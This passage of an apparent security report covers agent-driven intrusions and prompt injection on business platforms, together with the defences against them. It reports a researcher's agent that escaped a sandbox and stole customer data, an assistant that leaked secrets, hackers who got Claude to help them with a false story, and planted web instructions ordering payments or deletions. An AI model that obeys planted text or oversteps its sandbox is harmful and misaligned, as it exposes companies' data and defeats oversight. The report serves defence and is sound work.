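| What it did not reach | | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights |
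| Speed and detection | Its agents needed less than 12 hours to find the way in | Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice | Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
| Importance | Weak points in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security |

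Much of what the two companies say is compatible. An HR system would likely hold salaries and job offers, so they may be describing the same access, one by its most striking contents and the other by department. They are answering different questions about the tester's conduct, because a tester can read very little data and still fail to tell the owner everything he did.

Detection is harder to judge. Anthropic says it noticed "some" of the activity but doesn't say what it missed. It is also unclear whether "the same day" in its statement means the day its monitoring raised the alarm or the day Cathedral's report arrived. Infobae, an Argentine news site, makes the fair objection that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one, because Cathedral had time to read salaries and transcripts. But the 12 hours are the time the agents took to find the way in, and the published accounts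 don't state how long they then had access.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how serious the incident appears. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI-driven cybersecurity to the US government. According to Inc. Russia, it has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies recently gave it contracts. Infobae describes an alarming report as the company's best advertising. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and needs customers to trust it with their data, so it benefits if the incident appears small and caught early. An unnamed senior administration official warned that China could probably do the same, but the administration is working with Cathedral to model AI-related attacks.

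Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, gave the closest thing to an outside opinion after reviewing the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious and that Anthropic could have handled its outside vendors much better. He also called connecting third-party applications to company systems a severe problem for the whole industry.

Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It reports no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another security vendor, told TechRadar that an independent party should verify the fix.

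In these accounts, the agents belonged to Cathedral and attacked the vendors' software. None reports that Cathedral persuaded an agent inside Anthropic to help it. The coverage doesn't rule out that an agent in one of the affected products played some part, since neither the flaws nor the vendors' names are public, but nobody has suggested it.

Infobae also describes a similar entry into OpenAI in July 2026. Three researchers from Hacktron AI started with a doctored image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a bounty of $6,500. Infobae's explanation is that AI laboratories guard their models closely but pay salaries and sell licences with the same tools as ordinary companies.

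### Intruders who bring their own agents

Cathedral had an invitation from a bounty programme, at least at first, but other people use similar agents without one. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes an open-source framework that appeared on 26 July 2026. Its user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps of the attack. The developer meant it for authorised security tests, but intruders were using it within weeks. By the time the developer withdrew the code in October, other people had copied it more than 12,000 times.

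Microsoft found that intruders had been using ARTEX since August to search public code for passwords and keys that developers had left there by mistake. The agents used those that still worked to break into companies' Azure and Microsoft 365 accounts. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that a group linked to China aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding the agents at important decisions. It confirmed that the intruders broke into nine of them and continued their work there. Google's researchers consider the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

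One ARTEX intrusion was accidental. In November 2026 WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, confirmed that a researcher's agent had broken into an application used by its sales staff and taken customer data. The agent had escaped from an isolated test environment while the researcher was running a benchmark. The researcher said he had deleted the data. WorkOS admitted security failings and said it had been slow to notice the agent's requests. It has since cut its internally developed tools off from the internet.

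In all these cases the agents broke into systems much as human intruders do, with leaked keys and software flaws, but faster. In one well-known case real intruders did deceive an AI agent, but they were running the agent themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports on a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group probably backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded against a small number. To get Claude's help, the group told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and split the attack into small tasks.

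The group persuaded Claude with a false story that gave its requests a respectable purpose, and *Agents of Chaos* describes the same kind of persuasion. But Claude had no access to the target companies' systems, so it had to steal usernames and passwords, as a human intruder would. A company's own agent already has access, so an intruder might want to deceive that agent instead.

### Instructions planted on the public web

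There is plenty of evidence that people plant instructions for agents they don't run. In 2026, three security teams published what they had found on live websites.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in prompt injections. Most of these pages were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection to other researchers, so Google used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text as either related to the page's subject or out of place. People then reviewed the results.

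Some people planted the text as a prank, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others wanted assistants to summarise their pages well, or to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and at least one was a site owner's experiment. It also found pages that told an agent to delete the files on its user's computer, but thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

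Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It does not give the counts. If they were small, such as a rise from 25 cases to 33, the increase could easily be chance.

Unit 42 looked at pages that its own monitoring had detected. It describes twelve cases in detail, along with an earlier one from December 2025 that it believes was the first of its kind. That page was a fraudulent advertisement for "military" glasses, with fake customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to instruct an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against an ad checker in real use.

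Among the other twelve, one page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another told them to buy a pair of running shoes. A job seeker's page told AI recruiters to rate him as extremely qualified. A blogger told agents to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Across everything Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by destroying data, at 14.2 per cent. Getting past AI content checks was third, at 9.5 per cent in Unit 42's text but 5.5 per cent in the description of its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because with it the shares in the chart add up to almost 100 per cent.

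Unit 42 rates each case by what the page's author wanted, since it has little information about which attacks worked. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent with a database ever read the page. This is a reasonable way to decide what to block first, but the 14.2 per cent figure covers pages with destructive instructions and doesn't measure how much data anyone lost.

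The third team, at the security company Forcepoint, searched for four stock phrases, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Sewani describes ten of the pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The attackers' aims included committing payment fraud, stealing a secret key, deleting files and sending visitors to a particular site. The $5,000 PayPal page is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

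Sewani draws stronger conclusions than his ten pages support. He writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't identify any agent that did so or any victim. Some of the pages may also be more innocent than he suggests. The one that asks for a secret key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Another is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for camouflage, but it may be a joke. He sees signs of organised tools shared between sites. Google, which searched far more widely, mostly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and that explanation fits most of Sewani's examples at least as well.

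| | Where the team looked | What it published | Evidence that an attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of billions of public pages | Types of aim, and a 32 per cent rise in malicious cases | None |
| Unit 42 | Pages that its own monitoring detected | Thirteen cases, and the share of each aim | None confirmed against ad checkers in use |
| Forcepoint | Live sites containing one of four phrases | Ten cases | None |

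All three companies sell security products or have AI products of their own to protect. The evidence from Unit 42 and Forcepoint supports the claim that people are trying the technique in public, mostly crudely, but both companies make the stronger claim that it is "actively weaponized".

Some attempts look like organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. One used pages posing as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. That takes more effort than hiding a joke in a blog, and the disguises suggest that the attackers had thought about what agents look for.

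Khodayari (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that models complied with such text at rates of up to 8 per cent. The highest rates came from smaller models that received a page as plain text. Models complied less when the input kept the page's structure, which gives some clues about which part of the page a sentence comes from. Most planted instructions therefore probably fail, although if thousands of agents read a page, a few could still obey it. The PayPal page also needs an agent that can make payments.

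The main weakness of this evidence for business platforms is that none of it is known to come from inside them. Google's archive leaves out pages behind a login, and none of the three teams reports searching companies' tickets, sales leads or Slack messages. An intruder who wanted a particular company's Salesforce data would plant text in that company's Salesforce records, as the ForcedLeak and SalesBleed researchers did, and might have no reason to put anything on a public website. The surveys show that many people know the technique and that some want to profit from it, but the surveys could not have detected its use inside a business platform.

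### Whether the full attack has happened

This report examines attacks in which a real intruder gets into a company's business platform, or gets text into it, and the company's own agents then do the intruder's work. A limited search of recent news found no confirmed case with both parts, and each of the real cases above lacks at least one.

| Case | How the intruder got in | Whose agents took part | Victim's agents persuaded? |
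|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen tokens of an AI chat product | Nobody's, as far as is known | Not reported |
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Usernames and passwords taken from company databases | The intruders' own, which they had deceived | Not reported |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026 | Flaws in third-party business software | Cathedral's | Not reported |
| WorkOS, 2026 | An exposed internal sales application | A researcher's, by accident | Not reported |
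| Planted web text, 2025–26 | Not inside any company's platform | Whichever agents read the pages | No confirmed success |

The flaws that came closest, such as BodySnatcher on ServiceNow and the hidden instructions in Salesforce's enquiry form, are known only from researchers' tests.

Intruders may have done this without anyone recognising it. The Drift intruders deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, and Google advised Drift's customers to search them for the network addresses and software the intruders had used. That works when a thief queries Salesforce from his own server. If an agent obeys a planted ticket, even complete logs may be little help, because the agent's actions look routine, as in Park's example of the ticket-sorting agent.

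Agents can also leak secrets for weeks without any intruder. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes an AI coding assistant that an engineer had asked to check some software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file that held the one key it needed, along with production passwords and a token for the HR system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells a product for monitoring such assistants, but it is plausible because the mechanism is ordinary. A company that doesn't notice its agent leaking passwords by accident may also miss a leak ordered by an intruder, or notice it and assume it was an accident.

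Victims also publish little about how intruders got in. Anthropic's case was news around the world, but outsiders still don't know which products Cathedral went through. A company that found a planted instruction in one of its sales leads might fix the settings, notify the customers whose data leaked and never mention the agent.

The other possible explanation is that intruders have had little reason to attack through agents. With Drift's tokens, they could run the same few queries at one company after another, without a model that might refuse. Someone who plants text has to guess which agents a company runs and what they can do, then wait for an employee to start one, and the agent may still ignore the text. Google wrote in its account of its web survey that attackers used to regard indirect prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and that even when they hijacked an AI system, it often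 couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably.

Both explanations are probably partly right. If intruders had robbed hundreds of companies this way, investigators would very likely have traced at least one theft back to a planted record. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that the attack is not yet common, though it does little to show that nobody has done it.

Injection attacks are also getting easier. Google expects them to grow in number and sophistication, because agents have become more capable and more valuable as targets, and intruders have begun to automate their own work. Guessing how a company has set up its agents is tedious for a person, but an attacking agent already inside a platform could read the settings and write an instruction to fit them, at each of 200 companies in turn. Nobody has reported this either, but it would remove much of the work that has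 so far made injection harder than using stolen tokens.

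## Which defences hold

Intruders have so far found stolen keys easier to use than planted instructions, but companies are already deciding how much their agents may do unsupervised. An operator can choose a model trained to resist injection and add filters, have a person approve actions, restrict what the agent can reach, or use a design in which outsiders' text can't determine the agent's actions. Training and filters help only when the model or filter recognises an attack. The other defences can limit the damage even after a planted ticket has misled the agent.

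### Training models to resist

Developers train a model to resist planted instructions by giving it tasks that contain them and rewarding it for finishing the user's task anyway. People write such attacks slowly, so OpenAI trained a model to write them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained this attacker through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored too well on the usual tests for the results to distinguish between them.

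Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. Training on such a collection does not necessarily teach a model anything about other attacks.

Still, the best models have improved quickly. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, measures how often attackers succeed with one attempt and within 15. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 against Claude Opus 5, down from 0.5 and 5.5 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, the best non-Anthropic model in the comparison, and 20.0 per cent against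 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

How models rank on resistance to attack depends on the test. When Anthropic tested its models in a web browser without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent against the cheaper Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sonnet 5 was the more vulnerable of the two, with an attack success rate of 5.9 per cent within 15 attempts.

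The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This result presumably includes the safeguards, since some attacks succeeded against the model alone. It is a good result, but if attacks really succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successes about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

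Tests by other companies in the second half of 2026 show a much wider range. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tests eight models as business agents in 147 scenarios.

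| Test | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| PromptArmor, business tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% | Grok 4.5, 91.4% |
| Cohen and Segal, business scenarios | Failed in more than half | Failed in more than half |

PromptArmor and Alice, the company that published Cohen and Segal's test, both stand to gain from high attack success rates, and PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks. But their tests resemble an agent's work on a business platform more closely than most do. Opus 5 failed in 10.0 per cent of PromptArmor's cases, five times its failure rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. An operator can therefore use low rates on general tests to choose between models, but should not expect the same rates on its own help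 desk.

More resistant models can also cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheap Haiku 5.5 resisted hidden commands less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a graphical screen, so the difference may matter less for agents that only use defined tools, as ServiceNow's usually do.

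In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that testing with a fixed list of attacks creates a false sense of security, because real attackers adapt to the defences they face.

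### What a 1 per cent success rate means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent attack success rate against Anthropic's defences as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The risk is meaningful because an intruder who can file one ticket can usually file many.

The calculation for the planted Salesforce leads can be written generally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

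1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the success rate for each attempt would have to be no higher than about one in 10,000.

Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will succeed. Suppose one planted ticket in ten exploits a real weakness and works a tenth of the time, while the other nine never work. A ticket picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of working. An intruder who submits 100 tickets, each picked afresh, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But if she picks one ticket and submits it 100 times, her chance is only about 10 per cent, because nine times out of ten she will have picked a ticket that never works.

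Published results show how far real tests depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
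| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, most of all over 100 or 200 attempts. Some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others, and in the hardest ones further attempts add little to the chance of success. The formula can also understate the risk, since an intruder who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time.

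The intruder's skill also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports one set of competition results, not limited to prompt injection, in which 1,179 of 4,508 participants accounted for all 157,308 successes. A single average success rate hides the difference between those participants and an amateur.

After choosing a model, operators can't do much about the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but they can reduce the number of attempts. They can limit how many tickets one outsider may file and remove a planted record after the first sign of trouble, so that the next employee's question doesn't cause the agent to read it again.

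### Filters and the attacks they have seen

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that inspects text before the agent reads it or checks what the agent is about to do. An operator can add one without changing the agent's own model. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, safeguards of this kind lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine tickets.

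Microsoft seems to have relied on a filter to repair Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity copied a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had presented as a showcase. The agent forwarded customers' requests to the right employee and could look up customer records to fill in missing details. Any email sent to its inbox started it. Zenity connected its copy to Salesforce and emailed it instructions. Without any employee needing to click anything, the agent replied with a file listing which employees handled which accounts, and later with dozens of full customer records.

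Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a filter that recognised the planted text. Sharbat compares this to blocking one sample of a malicious program and writes that injection was still possible with different wording. *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its 2025 conference demonstrations, lists the flaw as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". It also reports that Zenity had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet.

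Sharbat recommends listing the exact addresses that may start such an agent. That suits an internal agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept email from strangers. Here it would have been more useful for the platform to let the agent email only employees. Its job was to forward requests to them, so it didn't need to email outsiders. With that limit, no wording could have made it send the records to Zenity's researchers.

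A filter can also react too late. In October 2026, researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, a general-purpose AI agent that can read its user's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus detected their first planted email and told the user. But Salt Labs noticed that the agent had started following the email's instructions before a security check interrupted it. The researchers then disguised the instructions, and Manus ran code from the email on its server before warning the user. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

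Manus treated content from a stranger's email as something it was allowed to run. A warning afterwards can help a company revoke tokens and look for damage, but it can't recall an email or recover a stolen file. To prevent harm, a check has to finish before the tool starts. Salt Labs called such filters "necessary but not sufficient" and wanted security to also cover what an agent does with its tools.

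The Decoder reports that Zenity's Michael Bargury draws a similar distinction between soft boundaries, such as training and filters, and hard boundaries, which make an action technically impossible. He calls a soft boundary "an imaginary boundary". That is too dismissive, since an attack that fails 99 times in 100 takes an intruder more effort than one that always works. But an operator can't rely on a filter to stop every attack.

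### Approval by a person

Supervised execution, in which a person must approve certain actions, can stop an attack that neither the model nor the filter detected, and it might have done so in Costello's test and the Einstein attack. But BodySnatcher's approval requests went to the intruder, the builder of the forged ChatGPT agent turned approvals off, and the Salesforce leak needed no action that required approval on the platform. Approval requests therefore have to reach somebody the intruder can't impersonate, and the agent must not be able to change the approval rule.

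The software also has to verify that a person really answered. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant started some built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click was genuine, so another browser extension could forge one and have the assistant read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the assistant then read the email silently.

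Even a genuine person may approve the wrong thing. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The employee who approves them will see a malicious one about every 50 working days. At ten seconds each, the approvals take her more than half an hour a day. If she gets tired and reads only one request in five, she will catch at most a fifth of the malicious changes, and the records will list the rest as approved by a person.

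Intruders can make this worse by hiding what the agent has done. In the competition with 13 models, attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues write in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that concealment leaves users "likely to accept harmful outcomes as legitimate". An approval request should therefore show the actual recipient and contents, which the platform can take from the tool call. If the agent writes the description instead, planted text may influence it.

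The other drawback of human approval is that it limits automation. An agent that processes tickets overnight is of little use if it waits until morning for an answer. Vendors have started to replace the person with software, which removes the tedium but turns the human check back into a filter. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that since mid-August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has by default used an automatic safety check instead of asking for permission. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic and recorded no successes. Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. His sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it shows that the zero applied only to those 72 scenarios.

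Operators can reduce fatigue by requiring approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, assigning a role or changing a customer's contact details. If the employee in the example saw five such requests a day, she could reasonably read them all. The agent could still read tickets and draft replies on its own, so the company would lose little automation. However, this defence depends on the operator having identified the dangerous actions correctly. In Costello's test, the action that leaked data was an ordinary edit to a ticket, which might not be on the operator's list.

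### Removing one of three abilities

Limits on an agent's permissions apply even if planted text deceives it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out) helps an operator decide which limits matter most. If any of the three is missing, data theft fails even if the agent follows every planted instruction.

The trifecta covers theft, but an intruder may want to change data instead, as in the Einstein attack. In October 2025, Meta proposed a broader version that it called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

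- It processes input that the operator can't trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, Meta wants the agent to have human supervision or another reliable check on its actions. The table applies the rule to some invented agents.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside contact | May run unsupervised? |
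|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the public from published help pages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises tickets for staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarises tickets and can enlist an agent that edits records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Files reports from figures that only the finance team can enter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows why the operator has to count what an agent can reach through other agents as well as through its own tools. Separate agent teams on ServiceNow, lists of permitted destinations on Salesforce and narrow roles on AWS can each remove a property that an agent doesn't need.

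Willison welcomed the rule but disagreed that any two of the properties are safe together. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data, for example by closing every open ticket. The rule is therefore better treated as a minimum than as proof of safety.

The rule covers only one session, which leaves another gap. An agent might read a stranger's ticket, save a note about it and later start a new session with access to payroll. The note then looks like the company's own data, though the stranger may have written part of it. The poisoned memories in AgentCorruption persisted this way. To apply the rule properly, the platform would have to record that the note came from an untrusted source.

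The main drawback is that many of the most useful agents need all three properties. For example, a sales agent needs them to read enquiries, look up the customer and reply. The Decoder reports that hard boundaries reliably stop some attacks but limit what a product can do, and that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. An operator's own staff may also press it to relax them, because staff will notice a missing feature every day but may never notice an attack that the restriction prevented.

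### Planning before reading

Another approach keeps all three abilities but prevents untrusted text from determining how the agent uses them. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. One model plans the work and never receives outsiders' text, while the other reads that text but has no tools.

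Suppose a help-desk employee asks for a summary of a ticket and wants the agent to email the right repair guide to the person who filed it. The guides are for employees only. An intruder has filed the ticket and planted instructions in it to fetch a colleague's ticket and send it to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request and writes a short program. The program fetches this one ticket, extracts the fault and the sender's address, finds the matching guide, emails it and displays a summary.
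2. The interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the ticket, it labels the text with its source and with who may see it.
3. The reading model receives the ticket and returns the fault, the address and a summary. It may believe the planted text, but it can't call a tool, so the most it can do is return false answers.
4. The interpreter keeps the labels on everything that comes from the ticket. It still knows, for example, that the address came from whoever wrote the ticket.
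5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in code. The guide is for employees only, so if the address is outside the company, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

The colleague's ticket stays safe because the program has no line that fetches it, and the planted text cannot add one. The labels guard against a subtler attack, in which the plan is harmless but the intruder changes a detail such as the recipient. Willison proposed a similar division between two models in 2023, but his design lacked the labels, so a false address could still have redirected the email.

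Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with planted instructions in the material that the agents read. With its guarantee in force, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent that an unprotected system completed. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

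Even with CaMeL, planted text can still put a false claim in the summary, such as that a manager has approved a new password, and the employee may act on it. If the screen loads images from the summary, data could leak as it did in the Salesforce attacks, unless the operator also sets a policy on what the screen may display. CaMeL would not have stopped BodySnatcher or the forged ChatGPT agent either, because the intruder's words arrived as the user's own request, the planning model's only trusted input.

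Some work can't be planned in advance. An employee may tell the agent to do whatever a ticket asks, within reason, but a planner that can't see the ticket doesn't know which steps that will require. The operator could write fixed procedures for common requests, such as a broken laptop or a forgotten password, and let the model that reads the ticket only choose among them. An intruder could then trigger the wrong procedure but not invent a new one.

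Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current. If they are too loose, the interpreter will permit the theft, and if they are too strict, it will keep asking the employee for approval and approval fatigue will return. A large company has many kinds of record and exceptions about who may see them, so a benchmark of 97 tasks can't show how much work its policies would take.

FIDES is a design of the same type as CaMeL. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft developed it to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement to control the flow of information in an agent system.

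### Whether anyone can remove prompt injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there may never be a complete solution to these attacks. He advised that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. NIST, the US standards agency, says the danger is growing as companies give agents more tasks that involve emails, websites and other outside material.

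CaMeL's guarantee is compatible with David C's claim, which is about what a model can do. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the reading model will sometimes obey the wrong text, so it takes away that model's tools, which fits his advice to limit the damage. An operator can therefore have a firm guarantee about which actions planted text can cause, but not about what the model will treat as true.

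There is still disagreement over how much useful work fits such a design. If most requests can be planned before the agent reads the ticket, the design could remove most of the danger and leave training and filters to deal with false summaries. If agents are valuable mainly because they decide what to do after reading, operators will keep depending on defences that let a small share of attacks succeed. The AgentDojo result favours the first view, but its tasks begin with fairly clear requests from a user. Many jobs on a business platform begin with a stranger's email and involve no user.

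A help desk probably handles both routine and unusual requests. Password resets and equipment requests follow known steps, so the operator could give the agent a fixed plan for each and let it run unattended. For unusual tickets, the agent could read and draft but need a person to approve any change. That person would then have few enough approvals to read each one properly.
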